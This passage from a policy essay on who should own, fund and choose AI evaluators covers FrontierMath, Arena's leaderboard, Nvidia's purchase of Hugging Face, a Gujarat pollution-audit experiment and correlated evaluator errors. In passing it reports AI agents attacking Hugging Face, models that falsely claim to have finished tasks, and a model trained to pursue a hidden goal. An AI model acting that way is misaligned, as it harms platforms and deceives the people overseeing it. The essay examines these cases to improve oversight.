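Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because few people can read the questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems, a year and a half after the test first received news coverage.

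Epoch has since tried another arrangement with *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch can publish the questions because there are no answers to leak. A program called a verifier checks any proposed solution. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the pilot has 14 problems, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work with a grant. Epoch charges for the verifiers and promises to offer access uniformly and never exclusively. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it.

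Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* names Epoch as the sole owner of the new test. When the full project launched in July 2026, OpenAI was the only company that had bought the verifiers, so Epoch still gets money from a developer it tests. But OpenAI is now a customer and cannot stop a rival from buying the verifiers too.

The new test also gets used up, because Epoch removes each problem once somebody solves it and has to pay mathematicians for more. And the method works only when a computer can check the answer and publishing the question is harmless, which rules out problems such as how to make a virus more dangerous.

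### Arena: a ranking that sells services to the companies it ranks

LMArena, now called Arena, turns its users' comparisons into a score for each model. If one model is 17 points ahead of another, users should prefer its answers about 52 per cent of the time.

Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Besides Meta's 27 privately tested versions, they counted ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. To see how much luck could affect a developer's best score, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

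Singh and colleagues also found that large developers received more of the Arena data. They estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4 per cent of it and Google's 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) received 29.7 per cent between them. The data can be valuable for training. When the researchers raised its share of a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. They also calculated that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

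Eight of the paper's 13 authors disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena replied that it had published its policy on private testing in March 2024. It said open models accounted for 40.9 per cent of comparisons, and pointed out that an AI model, not people, judges ArenaHard. It added that the difference between the two identical copies' scores was within the margin of error.

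The two sides disagree most about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena rightly objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Arena estimates that a developer that tried 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

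New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but if the versions really differ, a developer still gains by choosing the one that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. But voters may prefer a chatty or flattering model, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first replies did not address developers' freedom to hide their lower scores.

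Arena has since tightened some rules. According to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena keeps a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. But developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately.

The developers Arena ranks are also its customers. By June 2026, its sales of detailed evaluations to developers and other businesses were running at $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October it raised another $200 million and added an alignment ranking, which covers behaviour such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reported that several OpenAI models led the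 preliminary results. LMArena announced in January that OpenAI is among the companies that use Arena's evaluations to improve their models.

None of this shows that Arena favours its customers. Its only direct competitor closed in March, so a developer that dislikes its score can't easily switch to another public ranking. But outsiders would have less reason to worry if Arena published the score of every version it tested, as Singh and colleagues recommended.

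### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Even free tests and models need a host, and many evaluators download them from Hugging Face, which holds more than 3 million models and 500,000 data sets. In September 2026 Nvidia, whose chips most large AI developers use, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) calculated that this is about 86 times the company's yearly revenue. Nvidia therefore presumably expects more from the platform than its current fees.

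Hugging Face had turned down an investment from Nvidia about eight months earlier. Its executives told the Financial Times in January that the platform's strength came from its neutrality, according to Gizmodo.

Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia has good reason to keep these promises, because free models encourage more companies to buy computing power. Microsoft has kept GitHub, the code-sharing site where the AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, open to rivals since buying it in 2018.

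But Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so it would own the place where people compare its models with others. It could keep every promise and still show its own models first in searches, or charge more for storage. Evaluators also need old versions of models to stay available so that they can repeat tests. They could reduce the risk of losing access by keeping copies of public models and tests elsewhere.

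Copies would not help with secret tests. Nvidia's announcement does not mention the private data sets that users store on the platform. An evaluator would be unwise to keep a held-out test on a company's computers if that company's models might be tested on it. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is another reason for caution.

### CalCompute and secure test sites

California plans to offer researchers computing power through a public cloud called CalCompute. A 2025 state law started the planning but left the project dependent on money from the legislature. In late 2026, a panel of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom suggested funding it with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, CalMatters reported. Xavier Becerra, who had just been elected to succeed Newsom, had supported funding CalCompute during his campaign.

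If CalCompute gives evaluators a share of its time, a university group could use it for white-box tests of an open-weight model without asking a developer for free credits. It would help much less with testing a model like Claude, which runs on computers its developer controls. The group would need the developer's permission for those tests, and perhaps money for tokens.

A secure test site could help with such models if both the developer and the evaluator trusted its owner. The developer would bring a copy of the model, and the evaluator would bring the secret questions. The site's staff would run the test, release the agreed results, and keep each side from taking the other's secrets. The site would need enough computing power to run the largest models and enough security to persuade developers to let a copy leave their buildings.

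Aircraft makers also needed expensive test equipment after the Second World War. In 1949 Congress authorised the government's aeronautics committee to build large wind tunnels and make them available mainly to industry. The law required the committee to allocate time in the public interest. A public AI test site would need a similar rule, or the largest developers might book most of the time for their own work.

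### What each asset needs from its owner

| Asset | What it needs most | Suitable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Openness, and steady money for repairs | A public body or nonprofit, under a licence it can't withdraw |
| Tests of ordinary misuse | Rules that developers and buyers both accept, with some questions hidden | A member-owned body in which developers can't outvote everyone else |
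| Tests of dangerous abilities | Secrecy, and steady money for new questions | A public body, or a nonprofit that it funds |
| Public rankings | Neutrality | A nonprofit, or a company that publishes every score |
| Hosting platforms | Neutrality, and lasting access to old versions | A company bound by contract, with copies elsewhere |
| Computing power and secure sites | Steady money, security and a fair queue | A public body |

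One organisation can own several of these tests, tools and sites, but free software developers are used to showing their work to anyone, and whoever keeps an AI test about biological weapons should show it to almost nobody. The AI Security Institute would do well to give the two jobs to different teams.

Owners also change, as Scale AI and Hugging Face show. A new owner can't recall software that people already hold under a free licence, but it can read a secret test as soon as it takes over. Whoever pays for such a test should therefore require by contract that the questions pass to another keeper if a developer buys the organisation that holds them. The new keeper would still have to replace many of the questions, because the old keeper's staff would know them.

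## Who should pay and choose the evaluator?

Whoever pays for an evaluation can usually set conditions on it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see nearly all of it, and developers that hire evaluators often decide what the evaluators examine and publish. Turning an evaluator into a nonprofit would not take these powers away from the developer. Someone other than the developer could instead choose and pay the evaluators, without changing the evaluators themselves. Economists tried this with private pollution auditors in India.

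### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment conducted with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier plants to submit a yearly audit. In the class of plants the experiment covered, each plant hired and paid a private firm to visit three times a year and measure pollution in its air and waste water.

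Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements, even though the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

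1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The researchers had raised this money for the study, so they did not test whether plants would put up with a levy.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
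4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system and found that auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For dust and soot, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to satisfy the law but not so low as to look suspicious.

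The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some cheating probably continued, because 39 per cent of the auditors' dust readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

Private firms did the audits in both systems, and some worked in both at the same time. The firms that worked in both were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The improvement therefore did not come from finding more honest firms or changing who owned them.

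About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished plants. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants just over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also account for part of the average difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard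 deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They also warn that two years may have been too short for some problems to appear, such as collusion between the colleges and the auditors.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central pool, because the plants in the new system got all the changes at once. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately.

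Auditors in the new system reported noticeably higher pollution from the start of the second year, exactly when their pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors also became more accurate after a recent repeat reading at plants in the old system, where they had not expected any checks. Both findings are weaker evidence than the main results because neither comes from a randomised comparison.

There are also good reasons to think the parts depend on each other. An auditor who has a guaranteed fee and doesn't expect anyone to repeat the readings can skip the measurements and keep the roughly 26,000 rupees that travel, sampling and laboratory work would cost. If plants still choose their auditors, a firm known for leniency will get more work even if a pool pays for the audits. An auditor who earns too little to cover the laboratory costs has a reason to invent the results, whoever assigns the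 work.

In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire its own auditor. But in England, central bodies have appointed most local councils' auditors since the 1980s. Tony Redmond's 2020 review for the government found evidence that the auditors' fees were at least 25 per cent too low for the work. Auditors later finished only about 1 per cent of the councils' 2022–23 audits on time. Low fees, staff shortages and more demanding rules all contributed to the delays.

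Paying AI evaluators from a pool would therefore solve only part of the problem. An evaluator that no longer fears losing a client has less reason to flatter the developer. But a for-profit evaluator on a fixed fee still earns more by doing less work, as the theory of Hart and colleagues predicts. The repeat readings dealt with this in Gujarat, but they are much harder to arrange for AI.

### Why AI tests are harder to recheck

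The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same equipment. The legal limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so everyone knew what counted as a failure.

A plain AI benchmark is fairly similar. A second evaluator can put the same questions to the same version of the model and compare the scores if the developer has kept that version and the first evaluator recorded its settings, tools and computing budget. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

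An open-ended search for weaknesses is much less repeatable. If two careful teams search independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw in a model's safeguards, there is a 42 per cent chance that only one will find it. A regulator that cut a team's pay after every mismatch would often be punishing bad luck. Teams might respond by trying only well-known attacks, because their results would then be more likely to match.

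Interviews are even harder to repeat. After an engineer tells one evaluator about a broken monitoring system, managers may fix it or tell staff how to answer the next evaluator.

Duflo and colleagues mention another way to check a monitor's work, a theoretical proposal in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could do this by training a hidden flaw into a copy of a model and giving the copy to an evaluator. Anthropic did something similar for research in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate. Three teams discovered the goal, but the fourth, which had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals, did not.

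Because the regulator knows which flaws it planted, it can tell whether an evaluator missed one or honestly disagreed about it. It would still need several trials, because even a team that finds 70 per cent of such flaws could miss the one in a single trial. The trials would also have to look like ordinary work, because evaluators who suspected a test would search harder. Nobody knows yet whether planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones.

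### Six ways to pay

The main ways of paying for evaluation give different people power over the evaluator.

| Source of money | Who can cut it? | Who picks the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | The developer | The developer |
| Voluntary pool | Any member, by leaving | The pool's administrator |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature | Whoever the law names, such as a regulator |
| Public budget | The legislature or a minister | A public body |
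| Donations | The donors | The developer, by granting or refusing access |
| Insurers or buyers | The insurers or buyers | The insurers or buyers, if the developer grants access |

Direct fees are the easiest to arrange, since they require only a contract between two parties. They also let the developer both choose and pay the evaluator. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state assembly member, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted developers "to let us back in". Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports her remarks. It also describes a proposal from Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, that companies and governments pool money for evaluators.

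The most detailed plan for such a pool is the AI Assessment Fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025. The leading AI companies would contribute, and philanthropists could add money. The Frontier Model Forum might help start the fund, but an independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would select and pay the assessors and move them to another company after a set period. It would also need a protected channel for assessors to report interference.

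Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company might pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be between $10 million and $50 million for a top company, about as much as large American companies pay for financial audits. That is much less than the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest, on average, in its project with Accenture. The two figures may not cover the same work, but a pool funded at this rate might leave evaluators with less money than direct payment does now.

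Public budgets don't depend on developers' goodwill, and a public body can choose the evaluator. But politicians can cut the budget for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, and they may not provide much to begin with, judging by the American centre's $10 million a year.

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't have to charge developers, but developers still choose who evaluates them. Donors can also attract suspicion. AFP reported that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

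Insurers and buyers want accurate results about the losses they might suffer, so they have less reason than developers to choose a lenient evaluator. A study cited by Duflo and colleagues offers some evidence for this. It compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

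But buyers find it hard to keep others from using what they paid for. The big credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors and began charging the rated companies around 1970. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings. A bank that paid for an AI evaluation could have the same problem if the findings leaked to its competitors. If the bank kept the findings secret, the public would learn nothing from them.

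### A levy on three developers

In a hypothetical example, three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, pay into a fund that needs £35 million a year for evaluations. Each contributes in proportion to what it spends on computing for AI.

| Developer | Yearly computing costs | Contribution if all three pay | Contribution if Alder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | £40 billion | £20 million | Nothing |
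| Birch | £20 billion | £10 million | £23.3 million |
| Cedar | £10 billion | £5 million | £11.7 million |

With all three paying, the rate is 0.05 per cent. If the pool is voluntary and Alder leaves after a critical report, the fund loses 57 per cent of its income. It can either cut its work to what £15 million will buy or more than double the rate for the other two. Birch might then leave too, and Cedar would have to cover the whole £35 million.

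Alder may not need to leave. It could tell the administrator that it would prefer to stay but has lost confidence in a particular evaluator. An administrator who stands to lose £20 million a year might drop that evaluator, and Alder would regain some of its power to choose.

A voluntary pool can make it harder for members to leave. If members had to give two years' notice, the fund would still collect £40 million from Alder and have time to find other donors. Members could also pay several years' contributions in advance. But a developer might refuse these terms, and nobody could force it to join.

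Under a compulsory levy, Alder owes £20 million whatever it thinks of the evaluator. It can pay less by spending less on computing or moving operations to places the law doesn't cover, or it can lobby the legislature to abolish the levy. Lobbying takes longer than cancelling a contract, and the public is more likely to notice it.

The law should set the fund's budget first and then divide it among the developers. Suppose Alder's computing costs fell to £20 billion. At a fixed rate of 0.05 per cent, the levy would raise only £25 million, although there might be just as many models to evaluate. With a fixed budget, the rate would rise to 0.07 per cent, and Alder and Birch would each pay £14 million and Cedar £7 million.

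How much each company pays also depends on what the charge is based on. Koivula and Tlaie suggest capital spending, which includes the data centres that a company builds but not the computing that it rents from others, so Google could face a large bill while a developer that rents most of its computing paid little. A charge on revenue would miss a company that has built a dangerous model but not yet sold it. A charge on computing costs would avoid both problems, although a company that also runs a search engine or an online shop would have to show which costs were for AI.

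### Anthropic's preference

The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces Anthropic's long-term preference for pooled or government money to the company's June policy document, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which set out what it wants governments to do about the most serious risks from AI. AFP reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture itself for now because it considers the work important and urgent.

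The preference seems to concern payment more than selection. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that each frontier developer should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and that governments and industry should make sure evaluators have funding and access. A developer could apparently still choose among the qualified evaluators. In Gujarat's old system, plants could choose only government-certified auditors, and the audits still produced false reports.

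Anthropic could go further without waiting for a law. It could pay its $1 billion into a fund with an independent administrator, and let the administrator decide whether to hire Accenture. The administrator would still worry about what would happen when the money ran out, but Anthropic could not dismiss an evaluator in the middle of a difficult review. Setting up a fund takes time, though, and Anthropic would bear a cost that its competitors did not.

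Even with a well-designed pool, Accenture would still have another reason to please Anthropic, because part of its consulting business relies on Claude. A fund could refuse to hire any evaluator that does a lot of other business with the developer it would examine.

### California's proposals

California may go further than Anthropic by taking the choice of evaluator away from developers. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's panel of experts recommended that the state consider having its officials assign evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters. The proposal is part of a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which also covers licences for auditors. None of it is binding unless the state legislature passes it into law, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

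Having the state assign evaluators would help even those who take no money from developers. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers in order to keep working with them. If the state decided which evaluators returned the next year, an evaluator would have less reason to worry about the developer's opinion. But the state would also need the power to make developers provide access. Otherwise, developers could stop cooperating with an assigned evaluator they disliked.

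Gujarat's random draw worked because the auditors all did the same job. AI evaluators have different skills, so the choice would have to be limited to those qualified for the task, such as testing for biological weapons or examining computer security. Some tasks may have only a few such evaluators. Drawing one of them at random would still be better than letting an official choose, because the official couldn't favour a friendly firm.

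Developers would probably ask for the right to reject an evaluator, and sometimes they would have a good reason, such as the evaluator's work for a rival. But even one rejection without a reason would help a developer get a lenient evaluator. If there are five qualified evaluators, a random draw gives the developer a 20 per cent chance of getting the most lenient one. If it can reject the first name and draw again from the other four, its chance rises to 40 per cent. The state should therefore require evidence of a specific conflict of interest before it allows a rejection.

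Changing evaluators often would also leave them less time to evaluate. If a team needs three months to learn how a developer's systems work, that takes up a quarter of a one-year assignment but only a twelfth of a three-year one. Duflo and colleagues recognise this problem in complex settings and suggest that assignments there might need to last longer than a year.

A developer and its staff may be less open with an evaluator the developer did not invite. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Less openness may be worth accepting when the evaluator is judging whether a model is safe enough to release, but a developer that wants help finding faults early could still hire its own evaluator.

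The panel's proposed surcharge on audit fees would fund CalCompute rather than evaluators, so it would not work like the levy on Alder, Birch and Cedar. Companies would still pay for their own audits, and the state would need to set the fees to stop companies from bargaining with the auditors it assigned.

A surcharge on audit fees also makes thorough audits more expensive. At a rate of 10 per cent, a developer that cut its audit spending from $20 million to $15 million would save $5.5 million, because it would also owe CalCompute $500,000 less. California could avoid this by basing the charge on developers' computing costs, so that the amount they owed CalCompute wouldn't depend on how much auditing they bought.

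## Are several evaluators better than one?

A state that assigns evaluators to developers also has to decide how many to send. In October and November 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a public test of school maths. Singapore's institute gave the model 89.9 per cent, Britain's gave it 94.8 and the American one 96.4, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. When the three teams compared their code and the model's answers, they found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and that their software picked out the final answer in different ways. Singapore's institute corrected its score to 96.2 per cent.

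### The case for several evaluators

Singapore's institute might never have noticed the problem if no one else had tested the model. A score that is too low on a maths test does little harm, but the same kind of mistake in a test of dangerous abilities could make a model look safer than it is.

Evaluators also have different blind spots. For example, one of the four teams that looked for the hidden goal in Anthropic's model missed it. The Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker reported that Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's in-house red team, told a 2024 workshop that her team works with outside specialists in particular harms because a varied team tests in more varied ways.

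Several evaluators are also harder to silence or influence than one. METR, for example, kept publishing assessments after American officials restricted CAISI's. A developer gains less from shutting out a critical evaluator if two others still have access.

A second evaluation makes it possible to judge how thorough the first was. Suppose Evaluator A finds 20 weaknesses in a model's safeguards and Evaluator B finds 15, including 10 that A also found. A found two thirds of the weaknesses that B found. If the two worked independently, A probably found about two thirds of all the weaknesses, so there are about 30 in total, including five that neither found. This estimate will be too low if both evaluators tend to find the same easy weaknesses.

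### The case for a single evaluator

Scores are easier to compare if they all come from one evaluator. The three institutes also gave Llama a reading test, SQuAD2.0, which includes some questions that the text does not answer. Britain's institute scored the model at 73.3, Singapore's at 77.5 and the American one at 82.7. These differences came from deliberate choices. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time on its instructions, while the others gave it basic ones. If the British institute had tested one company's model and the American institute another's, a gap of nine points could have come entirely from how they ran the test.

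Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, which describes a later joint exercise, recommends agreeing on the grading criteria in advance. It also reports that a common testing system made the work more efficient.

Responsibility is clearer with one evaluator, because everybody knows who missed a fault. When three evaluators miss one, each may have assumed that another was looking for it.

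Every extra evaluator has to hold some of the developer's secrets. If each organisation has a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, five organisations have a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one. Specialists are also scarce, and five organisations that each employ two experts on pathogens might do worse work than one that employs ten.

Evaluators can avoid duplicating work by dividing it. The American and British institutes had a limited period to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, according to US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that they ran "separate but complementary tests". Dividing the work lets evaluators test more in the same time, but where the tests don't overlap, neither institute can catch the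 other's mistakes. The four evaluators inside OpenAI also mostly have separate topics, so if Transluce missed a weakness in the company's alignment tests, the other three might miss it too.

A long list of participants can mislead readers about how many evaluators checked a result. Institutes from eight countries and the EU took part in a 2025 exercise on ten languages, but Singapore ran the tests for every language on its own platform, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). People in each institute read and graded the answers, which gave a separate check on the AI model that Singapore used as a grader, but only Japan and Australia independently repeated the tests, in one language each. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya's or Canada's institute had run a model in any of the network's three published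 exercises. Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money does not fully explain the pattern.

### How often would two evaluators miss the same fault?

Suppose a model has a fault that evaluators A and B both look for. Let pA and pB be the probabilities that A and B, respectively, miss it. Let MA be 1 if A misses the fault and 0 if A finds it, and define MB the same way for B. The product MA·MB is 1 only if both miss the fault, so its average is the probability that both miss.

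The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance equals the correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho), multiplied by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This gives

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

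If ρ is 0, knowing that A missed a fault doesn't help predict whether B missed it. If ρ is 1, A and B miss exactly the same faults.

Suppose evaluators A and B each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, the share of faults missed by both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. The square root in the formula is 0.16, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 8 percentage points and raises that share to 12 per cent. Out of 100 faults, A misses 20. B catches 16 of those if the errors are independent, but only eight if the correlation is 0.5.

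Adding a weaker evaluator that makes different mistakes can therefore be better. If it misses 40 per cent of faults, independently of A, only 8 per cent of faults would be missed by both.

The correlation also affects how best to spend a fixed budget. Suppose the same money could pay for one thorough evaluation that misses 10 per cent of faults or two cheaper ones that each miss 20 per cent. The two cheaper evaluations together miss fewer faults only if the correlation between their misses is below 0.375. Above that, the case for concentrating money and experts in one evaluator is stronger.

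B might even achieve a negative correlation by reading A's report and looking where A did not, but B might also trust A too much and stop looking.

### Why evaluators make the same mistakes

Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between the errors of organizations that evaluate AI, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers have measured it for AI models that grade other models' answers. Many evaluators use these grading models because human graders are slow and expensive.

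Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of statements were related, for example whether one followed from the other. He compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

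With n = 9 models and a correlation of ρ = 0.39 between their errors, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The nine models' majority verdict was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent if they had made their mistakes independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases.

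Using models from different companies helped only slightly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong, so evaluators who each choose the best available grader may make similar mistakes.

Other measurements vary, but all show a large loss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested labels for online shopping, found that 21 combinations of models and instructions were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Kohli estimated that panels of people were about twice as independent as his panel of models. But his tasks were simple classifications, so the figures may not apply to an investigation that lasts several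 weeks.

### A proposal for grading independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a way to account for shared errors in audits of AI agents, including audits in which another AI agent does some of the checking. They would grade each audit from 0 to 3 in three respects.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited AI | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
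|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited agent or its operators | The model, tools, safeguards and hosting | The audited agent |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The company or its AI supplier |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud provider | A supplier that invents records from the start |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with a right of access | No AI component | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

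The whole audit gets the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the developer's own model and relies on the agent's account of itself, the audit gets a 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow their explanation of correlated errors from engineering, where a single broken part can disable both a machine and its backup. Suppose two evaluators use the same AI grader, which makes both miss the same 11.1 per cent of faults. Each also independently misses 10 per cent of the rest. Each then misses 20 per cent of all faults, and both miss the same 12 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Adding a third evaluator that uses the same grader reduces the share that all three miss only to 11.2 per cent, whereas adding one that shares nothing with the others and misses 20 per cent of faults reduces it to 2.4 per cent.

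Shared questions or shared evidence can have the same effect as a shared grader. Two evaluators who read the same incomplete log will both miss what it leaves out. METR and Redwood Research, for example, both relied on OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Secure records would not necessarily solve this problem, because a digital signature can prove that nobody has changed a record but not that the record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked thousands of web pages and found that its software had cut some of them off at a size limit. They therefore want auditors to state what each important record covers and leaves out.

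They illustrate the proposal with an AI agent that checks a company's invoices. In the first case, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the supplier's logs. They calculate that this team would report 5.9 per cent of the faults the first agent missed in two categories, and none in two others. An outside firm that uses the same model family but has better records would report at least 8.9 per cent in every category. An internal team with a different model and secure records would report at least 51.6 per cent. If these figures were right, a company would do better to change its auditor's tools than to hire an outsider who uses the same ones.

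However, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these figures from assumed values, such as an internal team reporting 60 per cent of the faults it finds. Other plausible values would put the 5.9 per cent figure anywhere between 2 and 15.7 per cent. Their calculation also leaves out false alarms and any testing that human auditors do themselves.

The effect of adding similar evaluators is uncertain too. Some faults are hard for everybody to find, even people who share no tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict. If errors are correlated only because some faults are harder to find than others, adding similar evaluators keeps helping. In one of the paper's examples, 4.6 per cent of faults escape all nine reviewers if a shared component causes the correlation, but only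 0.9 per cent do if varying difficulty causes it. Measuring evaluators two at a time cannot show which explanation is right.

The proposal is still useful as a checklist. A regulator can ask two evaluators which graders, questions and records they used, and use the answers to judge whether their agreement means much, even if nobody can yet turn those answers into a reliable number.

### What should happen when evaluators disagree?

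The benefit of several evaluators also depends on whose verdict counts. Suppose three evaluators each miss 20 per cent of faulty systems and wrongly flag 10 per cent of sound ones.

If the developer may use any one favourable report, a faulty system passes unless all three evaluators catch the fault. The chance that all three catch it is 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent, so the system passes 48.8 per cent of the time. If any one evaluator can block the release, the faulty system passes only if all three miss the fault, and the chance of that is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. But a sound system then passes only if none of the three raises a false alarm. The chance of that is 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent, so the evaluators wrongly block it 27.1 per cent of the time.

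The table adds a majority vote and shows what happens if the three evaluators share the faulty grader from the earlier example. False alarms are independent in every case.

| Rule | Faulty system passes, independent errors | Faulty system passes, shared grader | Sound system stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three can approve | 48.8% | 35.2% | 0.1% |
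| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 13.6% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three can block | 0.8% | 11.2% | 27.1% |

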